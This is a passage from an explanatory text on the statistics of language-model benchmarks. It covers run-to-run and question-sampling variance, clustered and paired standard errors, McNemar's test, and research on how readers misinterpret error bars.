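Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the ICC alongside accuracy, as a measure of an agent's reliability. They consider a gain in accuracy trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 was more capable and more consistent.

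Their figures don't support the second half of that conclusion. They also report the question-sampling variance, which, together with the ICC, gives the answer-sampling variance. It was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's result on a given question changed more from one attempt to the next. GPT-4o was more consistent because it nearly always failed. The ICC rose because the question-sampling variance increased more, from 0.02 to 0.16.

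The ICC is a ratio that depends on the spread of difficulty among the items as much as on the system. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every item has an ICC of zero. If its chance is 90% on half the items and 10% on the rest, the ICC is 0.64, although the answer-sampling variance is 0.09 in both cases. The answer-sampling variance is therefore the better measure of how repeatable an agent's results are. The ICC is the right figure for planning, since it shows how much of the uncertainty more runs could remove.

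### When another run helps

Miller works out the benefit for his example of a benchmark with difficulty spread evenly from 0% to 100%, where the question-sampling variance is 1/12 and the answer-sampling variance 1/6. With K answers per item, the variance of the benchmark score falls to

(1 + 2/K) / 3

of its value for a single run.

| Runs | Variance relative to one run | SE for new items, with 200 items |
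|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 67% | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 44% | 2.4 points |
| Unlimited | 33% | 2.0 points |

The second run removes a third of the variance, and the fifth and sixth together remove about a twentieth. Miller's rule is to stop adding runs once the answer-sampling variance divided by the number of runs, K, is much smaller than the question-sampling variance.

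For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without first writing out its reasoning, he suggests running each question once and using the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score. This removes the variance that comes from sampling answers.

Repeated runs may narrow the interval much less on real benchmarks than in Miller's example. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the model that would benefit most.

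If new items are available, adding them reduces the standard error (SE) more than rerunning the same items. For a fixed number of answers, the variance from answer sampling is the same however the answers are divided between items and runs, while the variance from question sampling shrinks with every added item. For the inconsistent system, 1,000 answers give an SE of 1.7 points when collected as five runs over 200 items, and 1.4 points as one run over 1,000 items.

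That comparison treats new items as free, and Zhou and colleagues point out that writing and checking them is often the main expense. They derive the best number of runs from the two costs:

K = √( (answer-sampling variance / question-sampling variance) × (cost of a new item / cost of one answer) )

On their benchmark, the ratio of the variances was 0.28. Repeated runs became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs were best if it cost 88 times as much. They still see a reason to run a benchmark two or three times even when this adds little precision, because a single run can't show how the variance divides.

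### Lowering the temperature

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it selects each word. At a temperature of 0, the model should always select the most probable word, so its answers should not vary between runs. Miller advises against removing answer-sampling variance this way unless the researcher wants to study the model at a low temperature.

He imagines true-or-false questions on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature 0, the model always gives the answer it considers more probable, so it gets half of the questions right on every run and the other half wrong. The answer-sampling variance disappears, but the question-sampling variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The SE of a single run on 200 items stays at 3.5 points. Repeated runs could have reduced the SE towards 2.0 points at the original temperature,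 but they can't reduce it at temperature 0.

Lowering the temperature to 0 can also change the mean. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from one third to 100%, its true accuracy is 67% at the original temperature and 75% at temperature 0. The variance from sampling questions rises about fivefold.

Wang found the same trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. In comparisons between models, the variance from sampling answers was larger than the variance from sampling questions at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total variance hardly changed.

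Agents also vary from run to run at temperature 0. For all six agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the run-to-run SD at temperature 0 was at least as large as at the recommended setting. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent scored 31.4% at the recommended setting and 20.4% at temperature 0, with an SD of 1.0 point at both. The remaining randomness comes from the computation, for example from rounding that depends on how the server groups requests. A tiny rounding difference can grow into a different outcome. In two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same task, the first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run began searching for a particular piece of code and the other began looking through the source more widely. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

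### Estimating the two parts

With K answers to each of n items, and p̂ as the share of correct answers on an item, the estimates are

answer-sampling variance = mean of p̂(1 − p̂) × K / (K − 1)

question-sampling variance = variance of p̂ across items − (answer-sampling variance / K)

The subtraction is necessary because an average of a few answers still depends partly on luck, which makes the questions look more different than they are. Mustahsan and colleagues leave it out, and their ICC for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions falls from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. The missing subtraction explains most of this decline, which they attribute to regression to the mean.

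Wang applied such estimates to about 1,000 answers per question from each of many models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For comparisons between pairs of models, the question-sampling SE was typically less than half the answer-sampling SE. The public results for SWE-bench Verified contain one answer per task, which is enough to estimate only the total SE. Wang therefore used two models in training that had started from the same checkpoint (saved version), and found a question-sampling SE about one sixth of the answer-sampling SE.

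These results seem to contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that question-sampling variance dominates. The main reason is that Wang's figures describe the difference between two models on the same questions, where shared difficulty largely cancels. For a single model's score, Wang's fitted distribution of question difficulty implies an even split of the variance, or an ICC of 0.5. That is still below the 0.74 on LeetCode, where the temperature was only 0.3 and most problems were either easy or far too hard for a given model. No single ICC value can safely be assumed for a new benchmark.

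Researchers who have repeated a benchmark usually estimate its run-to-run SD from the run scores alone, and with few runs this works badly. If the run scores are roughly Gaussian, the relative error of their SD is about

1 / √(2(K − 1))

which is 35% for five runs. For the inconsistent system, whose true run-to-run SD is 2.9 points, the SD of five run scores would fall anywhere between 1.0 and 4.8 points in 95% of such experiments. The five scores that gave exactly 2.9 were a convenient invention.

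The item scores give a much more precise estimate of the run-to-run SD than the run scores do. The formula for answer-sampling variance uses the differences among the five answers to each of the 200 items. Dividing the result by n and taking the square root gives the run-to-run SD with a relative error of about 2%. In Wang's simulation, with 100 items, five runs and a 50% chance of success on every answer, the variance estimated from the run scores was about 500 times as variable as the one estimated from the item scores.

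This shortcut works only if chance affects each item independently. Any condition that helps or harms many items in the same run adds to the run-to-run SD but not to the item-level estimate. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) may provide an example. It reports 23 runs of one agent on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and an SD of 5.4 points. If the tasks were independent, the SD could be at most √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points, and would reach that limit only if all tasks were equally hard. With an ICC of 0.5, it would be 3.3 points. An SD from 23 runs has a standard error of about 15%, so 5.4 is not far above the 4.7-point limit, but it is well above what tasks of differing difficulty should produce. Some condition therefore probably affected many tasks in the same run. The paper attributes the variation to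 the agent and to the grader, a language model that rewrites its marking criteria each time, but does not measure how much each contributes.

### Two benchmarks that report both

In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) turned a detective board game into a benchmark of 37 questions, each marked from 0 to 3. They estimated a run-to-run SD of 0.08 from five runs each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The SD across questions was 0.89, which gives an SE of 0.15. They combined the run-to-run SD with this SE as √(0.08² + 0.15²) and reported an uncertainty of ±0.17 for a single run.

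The combination counts some of the variation twice, because the SD across questions already includes random variation in the answers. If the 0.89 came from single runs, 0.15 was already the full uncertainty. If it came from averages over the five runs, the full uncertainty would be about 0.16. The mistake makes little difference here, but for the inconsistent system the same calculation would give √(2.9² + 3.1²), or 4.2 points instead of 3.1.

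They also compared the models with five human players. GPT-4.1 scored at the 53rd percentile of human performance. The 95% interval for that percentile was 45th to 61st when they resampled only the runs, 34th to 71st when they resampled only the questions, and 1st to 82nd when they resampled only the players. With only five players, more runs or questions would have done little to reduce the uncertainty of this comparison.

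*AMLworld-Compact* averages its scores over five runs and reports the run-to-run SD and the sampling SE in separate columns, both in thousandths of a percentage point. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B had an SD of 5.6 and an SE of 0.9, while Qwen3.5-27B had an SD of 0.9 and an SE of 4.5. Without worked examples, GPT-OSS-120B had an SD of zero to the precision shown and an SE of 0.16, making it a real example of the consistent system. Readers can divide the run-to-run SD by √5 to get the uncertainty of the five-run average on the fixed items, which they could not do if the paper gave only a single combined "±".

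### The next run, other items and new training

Someone who is about to rerun a benchmark wants to know what score to expect. The run-to-run SD answers that, with the same small correction as in a prediction for a single new item:

run-to-run SD × √(1 + 1/K)

If five runs have an SD of 2.9 points, a new run will typically differ from their mean by 2.9 × √(1 + 1/5), or 3.2 points. Two single runs typically differ by 2.9 × √2, or 4.1 points, so a laboratory that repeats a published single-run evaluation and scores four points lower has no reason to suspect an error.

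The number of runs needed to show that one agent beats another on the same tasks also depends on the run-to-run SD. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with an SD of 1.5 points, each agent needs nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the 5% significance level, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. The calculation assumes that run scores are Gaussian. A standard test showed no significant departure from this in 11 of their 12 sets of ten runs, although ten scores are too few to reveal a moderate departure. The conclusion would apply only to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, regardless of the number of runs.

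A claim about ability beyond the benchmark requires the SE for new items. Wang criticises the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on run-to-run variation alone. The benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks, so for a single run of an agent that solves half of them, the SE for new tasks is at least 5 points, even if the agent gets the same score on every run.

Claims about a training method require repeating the training. The University of Edinburgh notes point out that an SE on a test set describes one trained model and doesn't show whether the method would work as well the next time. Training depends on random choices controlled by a number called the seed, and a different seed can produce a better or worse model. To show how much a future model's score will vary, the notes recommend the SD of the scores of several trained models, not the SE of their mean, which is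 that SD divided by the square root of the number of models. The SE measures how precisely the experiment estimates the method's average score, so it is needed for a claim that one method is better on average.

The scores of models trained with different seeds vary partly because each model's answers vary from run to run. If the scores of five such models, tested once each, have an SD of 4.0 points, and each model has a run-to-run SD of 2.9, the seeds contribute an SD of √(4.0² − 2.9²), or about 2.8 points. The item-level shortcut would miss this contribution, because a seed can make a model better or worse on many items at once.

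Wang tested whether the SE across items could replace repeated training by comparing models that differed only in their seed. If seeds had no effect beyond chance, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, and fewer than 5% did on HellaSwag, which tests choosing plausible endings. An SE from one trained model can therefore be too small or too large for a claim about its training method, and the only way to find out which is to train the model again.

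## Related questions and comparisons between two models

A standard error (SE) calculated as SD/√n is usually too small when a benchmark asks related questions, such as five about the same passage. When two models answer the same questions, combining their separate SEs usually overstates the uncertainty of the difference between their scores.

### Questions that come in groups

Suppose the 200 items are 40 passages with five questions each. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so the 200 scores carry less information than 200 unrelated ones. Miller therefore treats the passages as the independent draws and uses the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences:

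clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − mean)(sⱼ − mean) )

The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same group, counted in both orders. Its terms are the products d₁d₂, which average to zero if the questions are independent. Scores on questions about the same passage tend to fall on the same side of the mean, so the products are usually positive and the SE is larger.

Suppose the model gets all five questions right on 20 passages, four right on 10 passages and one right on the other 10. That makes 150 right answers, for which SD/√n is 3.1 points. Apart from the small difference between dividing by n and by n − 1, the clustered formula amounts to adding up the distances from the mean within each passage and squaring these totals. An average passage has 3.75 right answers, so the totals are 1.25, 0.25 and −2.75, and

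clustered SE = √(20 × 1.25² + 10 × 0.25² + 10 × 2.75²) / 200 = 5.2 points

If the model got every passage either entirely right or entirely wrong, the SE would be 6.8 points, as for 40 independent items.

Miller calculated both figures for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which includes each mathematics problem in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | SD/√n | Clustered SE | Ratio |
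|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The ratio follows the same rule as the error from pooling repeated runs. For groups of equal size m, the variance grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where the ICC is now the correlation between two questions in the same group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits this "design effect" to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Miller's ratios imply an ICC of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H, if the groups are about equal in size. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but it is worth only about 1,000 independent questions, while RACE-H is worth about 2,800.

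The effect can be much larger when software generates the questions from templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and its ICC averages 0.90 across 30 models. The benchmark therefore gives only about as much information as 130 independent questions. At 75% accuracy, the half-width of the 95% interval grows from 1.2 to 7.5 points. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an evaluation set of 17,942 rows built from only nine sentences. The paper resamples sentences rather than rows, because resampling rows would only show how the score might change with more rearrangements of the same nine sentences.

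### What counts as a group

*GYROval* cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that whether to cluster the SE depends on how the data were sampled, so correlated scores alone do not make clustering necessary. If the 40 passages represent many others, the SE has to allow for a different choice of passages, but differences between passages are not sampling error when only these 40 matter.

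In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show how much the choice of unit matters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used results for 15 models on 100 questions per subject, each asked with 100 different prompts. When they treated all 570,000 combinations of question and prompt as separate units, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they instead averaged the results within each subject and used the 57 subjects as units, the mean difference between any two models stayed the same, but the intervals widened enough that three models could each have ranked fourth.

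Using the 100 prompts as units gave nearly the same clear ranking as using every combination. The ranking stayed clear with a random selection of 57 prompts, so the intervals for subjects were wider not only because there were fewer units. The models' relative strengths also vary more between subjects than between prompts. Subjects are the right unit for a claim about knowledge in general, including fields that MMLU leaves out. For a claim about only the 57 subjects, the sample is the questions within each subject.

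### When there are few groups

The clustered formula needs many groups. With a single group, the distances from the mean add up to zero, so the SE comes out as essentially zero whatever the scores are. With G groups of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G of the true variance. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups, below which the estimate tends to be too low. The three benchmarks in Miller's table each have well over 50.

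Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on simulated benchmarks with between 3 and 100 questions. They drew an overall accuracy for each model, then varied the accuracy on each group of questions around it by a random amount. On small benchmarks, the formula's clustered intervals contained the true overall accuracy too rarely, as did intervals that ignored the groups. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian one that models the groups gave intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as they should at every size. It draws 10,000 possible combinations of overall accuracy and spread between groups, weights each by how well it predicts the number of right answers in every group, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted accuracies.

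The simulation favours this method because it generates the groups the way the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues got similar results when they changed the distribution of overall accuracies, but they kept the same assumption about how strongly the groups differ. That assumption corresponds to an average ICC of about 0.6, slightly above the estimate for DROP and far above the one for RACE-H. The simulation is still strong evidence against the clustered formula on small benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence that the Bayesian intervals would be accurate on a real benchmark with a handful of passages.

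A bootstrap can also account for groups of related questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups, so that all the questions on a passage are included or left out together. A bootstrap doesn't need a special formula for each kind of score, but it also underestimates the variance when there are few groups.

### Two models on the same items

Suppose model A gets 150 of 200 independent items right and model B gets 140.

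| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 130 | 20 |
| A wrong | 10 | 40 |

A leads by 5 points. Its SE is 3.1 points and B's is 3.2. If the two models had answered different items, the variances of their scores would add up:

unpaired SE = √(3.1² + 3.2²) = 4.5 points

But an unusually hard set of items would lower both scores, and this shared part cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The paired SE allows for that by treating the difference on each item as the item's score. The difference is 1 on the 20 items that only A got right, −1 on the 10 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 170. These differences have a mean of 0.05, and their squares have a mean of 30/200 = 0.15, so

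SD of the differences = √(0.15 − 0.05²) = 0.384

paired SE = 0.384 / √200 = 2.7 points

The 95% interval for A's lead is then 5 ± 5.3 points, or −0.3 to 10.3. The unpaired SE would give −3.7 to 13.7.

Miller also gives a formula that starts from the two separate SEs:

paired SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

In the example, the two models' item scores have a correlation of 0.63. Miller recommends that technical reports include this correlation along with the difference and its SE. He calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no more answers from the models.

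### Why overlapping error bars don't settle the question

A's 95% interval is 69% to 81% and B's is 64% to 76%, so they overlap a great deal. But neither interval would change if the models had answered different items correctly, as long as A still got 150 right and B got 140.

| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | SE of the difference | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
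| 105 | 45 | 35 | 15 | 4.5 points | −3.7 to 13.7 |
| 130 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 2.7 points | −0.3 to 10.3 |
| 140 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 1.5 points | 2.0 to 8.0 |

In the last row, B never succeeds where A fails, which is strong evidence that A is better. In the top row, the models' successes are unrelated, and the same lead could easily be due to chance. Two separate error bars can't distinguish these cases because they don't show which items each model got right.

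Overlap between error bars is a poor test of whether two scores differ significantly, even when the models answered different items. If the two scores have equal SEs, a difference of 1.96 × √2, or 2.8 SEs, is significant at the 5% level, but their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 SEs apart. Bars of one SE stop overlapping at 2 SEs, before the difference is significant. Two Gaussian 95% intervals can overlap whether or not the difference is significant, but a gap between them does imply a significant difference, since the SE of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two SEs.

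*DiagnosticIQ* infers from its half-width of 7.5 points that three leading models within a point of each other are not statistically separable, but this doesn't follow from the half-width alone. The paper's tests of the four closest pairs of top models are better evidence. They found no significant differences when rules were the units.

### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong scores, McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain how unevenly the items on which the models disagree are split between them. If neither model is better, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. If 30 disagreements split 20 to 10, the p-value is the probability that 30 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly.

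*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses the exact version, which takes this probability from the binomial distribution. In the example it is 0.099. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation with a continuity correction:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of items that only one of the models got right. The result is 81/30 = 2.7, which gives a p-value of 0.10 under a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Both versions tend to give p-values that are too high, because the split can change only in whole items. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value to 0.07. Arawjo recommends mid-p for right-or-wrong scores.

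Wang shows that the sign test, a closely related calculation, gives almost the same answer as the paired SE. The sign test divides the difference of 10 items by √30, which gives 1.83, while dividing the 5-point difference by the paired SE gives 1.84.

The 170 items on which the models agree don't affect the p-value, but their number affects the size of the difference: a split of 20 to 10 on a benchmark of 2,000 items would have the same p-value, but A's lead would be only half a point. An interval is therefore more informative than the test alone. In the example, a p-value of 0.07 doesn't mean the models are equally good, since according to the interval A could be ahead by as much as 10 points.

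### How large a difference has to be

Wang calculates the effect of pairing on HumanEval's 164 problems for typical models that solve about half of them. "Averaging" means taking the mean score of many answers to each problem.

| Method | SE of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
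| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Combining averaging with pairing works so well because averaging reduces the variance from sampling answers and pairing reduces the variance from sampling questions. The Llama 3 report gives unpaired 95% intervals of around ±7 points on HumanEval, so two of its models have to differ by almost 10 points before those intervals support a conclusion.

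Calculating a paired SE requires both models' item scores, which many papers don't publish. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb for this situation: the paired SE of a difference is close to the SE of one model's own score. If both models have item scores with variance V and correlation r, the variance of the differences is

2V × (1 − r)

This equals V when r is 0.5. Wang's explanation is that the same questions are hard for similar models, and that question difficulty accounts for about half the variance of their scores. In the worked example, the rule predicts a paired SE of 3.1 points, and the actual value is 2.7. For two models near 75% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the rule gives 1.9 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points could be chance.

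The rule fails for models that are close to guessing on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Their successes are nearly unrelated, so the unpaired SE is more accurate. Wang's data also come only from benchmarks where answers are scored as right or wrong, and the analysis does not adjust for groups of questions. On MGSM or DROP, the SE from the rule would probably be too small.

For planning a comparison, the variance of the item differences takes the place of the variance of the item scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, a benchmark needs

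n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / δ²

With the answer pattern in the worked example, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 460 questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, assuming that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. However, Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the differences. The stated assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions. Both figures assume that a model's score on a question doesn't vary randomly from one answer to the next. If the evenly spread values are instead chances of a right answer, and each model answers every question once, the requirement rises to about 3,600.

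### Comparisons on small benchmarks

The paired SE can understate uncertainty, as can the SE of a single score near 100%. If two models get the same 15 of 20 items right, every difference is zero, so the SE is zero and the interval has no width.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models with randomly chosen accuracies and mostly positive correlations. On small benchmarks, the Gaussian and bootstrap intervals for the difference contained the true value far less often than they should have, even when they used the pairing. The Bayesian method weights 10,000 random combinations of two accuracies and a correlation by how well each predicts the four counts in a table like the one above. The paired Gaussian interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the models were equally accurate, but worse when their accuracies differed.

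If only the two overall scores are available, Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing accuracies from each model's Beta posterior and subtracting them. The same draws give the probability that one model is better. If model A scores 150 out of 200 and model B scores 140, the probability that A is better is 87%, without the information that pairing would add.

Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval, which extends the idea behind the Agresti-Coull interval to two models. It adds one to each of the two counts of disagreements and two to the number of items, then applies the paired formula. In the worked example, the interval is −0.5 to 10.4 points. For two models that agree on all 20 items, it is ±12.6 points, whereas the unadjusted paired formula gives ±0.

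In Arawjo's simulations of 15 to 100 right-or-wrong items, which include very lopsided patterns of disagreement, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Bonett-Price | Bayesian paired |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of 95% intervals | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Worst-case coverage | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False-positive rate | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Real differences detected | 20.4% | 24.4% |
| Time per interval | 0.07 ms | 5.3 ms |

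Arawjo concludes that Bonett-Price is better than the Bayesian method on worst-case coverage and false positives, and much faster. The advantage is small, because both false-positive rates are well below the intended 5%, the Bayesian method detected more of the real differences, and five milliseconds is trivial next to the time it takes to run a model. A stronger reason to choose Bonett-Price is the number of items. Arawjo found that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, and Bonett-Price, a simple formula, has no such limit. The percentile bootstrap did much worse than either, with average coverage of 78.1%.

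### Groups and several models at once

Model comparisons often involve both groups of related questions and paired answers, and grouping raises the SE while pairing lowers it. In one of Miller's invented comparisons, a model leads by 2.7 points on MGSM. Pairing the answers but ignoring the groups would give an SE of about 1 point and make the lead look significant. Miller applies the clustered formula to the item differences, which gives an SE of 1.7 points and a 95% interval of −0.7 to 6.1 for the lead.

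Comparing many models also produces false positives. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. *evalci* adjusts the p-values for every pair it compares, so that a researcher can't correct only for the comparisons that look interesting. For intervals on small benchmarks, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which widens each interval so that all of them together have 95% coverage. With 45 pairs, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 3.25, and A's lead in the worked example would be 5 ± 8.8 points.

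## How readers interpret error bars and how they are reported

A correctly calculated standard error can still mislead a reader who takes it for a standard deviation. Error bars for the two look identical on a chart, and both are common. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012. About half of the error bars showed a standard error, a little over 40% showed a standard deviation, and only one showed a 95% confidence interval. In 5% of cases, the article did not specify what the error bars showed.

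### Two charts of the same data

Hofman and colleagues tested whether the choice of error bar changes what people believe about a result. Participants imagined sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent, with 250 "Ice Dollars" for the longer slide. They could rent a special boulder that averaged 104 metres per slide, compared with 100 for the standard one, both with an SD of 15.3 metres. With that much variation, the special boulder wins only 57% of the time. The difference between the means is about a quarter of an SD, which Hofman and colleagues consider typical of psychology, neuroscience and medicine.

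Every participant saw a chart of the two means, calculated from 1,000 simulated slides with each boulder. In one version, the bars extended 1.96 SEs on each side, which is less than a metre, and the axis ran from 99 to 105 metres. In the other, they extended 1.96 SDs, or 30 metres, and the axis ran from 70 to 130. A reader who saw only the SE bars would have to lengthen them by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, to get the SD bars.

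The first experiment had 1,743 participants, recruited online, after excluding those who failed an attention check. People who saw the SE-based bars expected to win 86% of the time with the special boulder and were willing to pay an average of 80 Ice Dollars to rent it. People who saw the SD-based bars expected to win 67% of the time and were willing to pay an average of 50. The boulder's actual improvement in the chance of winning is worth only 250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5 Ice Dollars. If the chance of winning really were 86%, the rental would be worth 90, so the mistaken belief is enough to explain the SE group's high offers.

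A fuller caption that gave both groups the SE-based and SD-based ranges helped only partly. With it, the offers were 72 and 54.

The second experiment, with 1,830 participants, added two displays. One kept the SE-based bars but stretched the axis to run from 70 to 130 metres. The other was an animation in which each frame showed one random slide with each boulder.

| Display | Average offer, in Ice Dollars |
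|---|---|
| SE-based bars, narrow axis | 88 |
| SE-based bars, wide axis | 70 |
| SD-based bars | 52 |
| Animated single slides | 49 |
| Actual value of the extra chance | 17.5 |

Stretching the axis halved the difference between the two kinds of bar, so part of the illusion comes from zooming in on the means. But it only slightly changed people's estimates of their chance of winning.

Other participants saw a special boulder that averaged 116 metres and won 76% of the time. With SE-based bars on the narrow axis, participants' expected chance of winning was only 3 points higher than for the weaker boulder, although the true difference was 19 points. Many people shown these bars had already given answers close to 100% for the weaker boulder. With SD-based bars or the animation, the difference in answers was 10 points.

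Finally, participants placed 100 balls along a distance scale to show how they expected 100 slides with each boulder to turn out. All groups got the averages about right. For the weaker boulder, the true SD was 15.3 metres. The spreads people drew had an average SD of about 11 metres after they saw SE-based bars, and about 17.5 metres after they saw SD-based bars or the animation.

These results favour the SD partly because every question concerned single slides, whose spread the SD describes. Participants did not have to judge how certain it was that the special boulder's average was higher, which is easy to see from the SE-based bars and hard to see from the 60-metre SD-based bars.

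A large benchmark could create the same illusion. Suppose models A and B score 75% and 70% on 20,000 independent items, with the same pattern of agreement as in the earlier 200-item example. The 95% intervals would extend only about 0.6 points on each side, so a chart zoomed in on the scores would show two short error bars far apart. But A would do better than B on 10% of the items, worse on 5%, and the same on the other 85%.

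### Experts make the same mistake

Most of these participants probably had little experience with error bars, and Hofman and colleagues left open whether scientists would do better. Two of the Hofman team were later part of a team that tested experts. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reported three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same findings presented with the precision of the estimate, the variability of individual outcomes, or both, and answered questions about the findings' size and importance.

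Seeing only the precision led even these experts to overestimate treatment effects significantly. The data scientists are the group closest to the usual readers of a benchmark table, so technical training probably does little to prevent this mistake. Seeing both precision and variability made estimates more accurate and, on average, did not appear to change people's other impressions of the results. This bears on Hofman and colleagues' concern that a combined display might need such a wide axis that small differences between means would be hard to read.

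Researchers also misunderstand confidence intervals. Hofman and colleagues describe a study in which researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine had to position error bars on a chart, and most did not understand how overlap relates to statistical significance. In another study they describe, researchers and graduate students endorsed, on average, more than half of a list of false statements about confidence intervals.

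### Showing outcomes that are only right or wrong

Plotting the individual observations is a popular way to keep readers from overlooking the spread. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that people tend to remember only the average, even when a confidence interval accompanies it, and suggests plotting a cloud of points without the mean. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* strongly recommends dot plots for small samples of continuous data.

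Showing individual results helps little when each item is scored right or wrong. A dot plot of model A's results on the 200-item benchmark has 150 dots at 1 and 50 at 0. Shifting the dots slightly so that they don't overlap produces two clumps, whose relative size conveys the score less clearly than "75%" does. An animation that shows one item per frame also works badly. At 2.5 frames per second, the speed Hofman and colleagues used, a viewer sees 25 items in ten seconds. The two models do equally well on about 21 of them, while two or three favour A and one or two favour B.

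*Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reserves bar graphs for categorical data, which includes right and wrong answers. For two models tested on the same 200 items, one bar divided into four parts would show every outcome: 130 items that both got right, 20 that only A got right, 10 that only B got right and 40 that neither got right. Plain frequencies may also work, such as "A solves 15 tasks in 20 and B solves 14". Hofman and colleagues cite research in which people judged probabilities better when they were written as "1 out of 10" than as "10%".

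The illusion may be weaker for binary benchmarks, because a reader who knows that each item is scored 0 or 1 can't believe that every item score lies near 75%. The reader could still overestimate how often the better model wins. The boulder experiments used continuous, bell-shaped outcomes, so they didn't test either possibility.

Plotting individual points is more useful for partial-credit scores, costs and repeated runs. For repeated runs, one dot per run shows the run-to-run variation without a "±".

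### Medicine's long argument over the standard error

Medical statisticians have complained for decades about papers that report the SE as if it described the spread of the data. Because the SE is smaller than the SD, this makes patients or cells look more alike than they are. In *High Incorrect Use of the Standard Error of the Mean (SEM)*, Wullschleger, Aghlmandi and colleagues (2014) checked every original article from 2012 in three cardiovascular journals. In *Reporting the standard error of the mean*, Manovic, Immelsjö and colleagues (2025) checked three journals of manual medicine, the field of chiropractors and similar therapists. Both papers also summarise older surveys.

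| Field | Year of the articles | Articles that misused the SE |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 1982 | 31% |
| Anaesthesia | 2001 | 12% to 28%, depending on the journal |
| Gynaecology | 2011 | 14% |
| Cardiology | 2012 | 64% |
| Manual medicine | 2017–2019 | 1.4% |

The cardiology figure combines two practices that Wullschleger and colleagues counted as misuse: describing the spread of the data with an SE, and printing an SE where readers would expect a 95% confidence interval. The second is a much milder fault, since the SE at least measures precision. Of the 441 articles, 260 (59%) used the SE to describe spread. The choice of journals was also biased, because the team picked the three after noticing the problem there.

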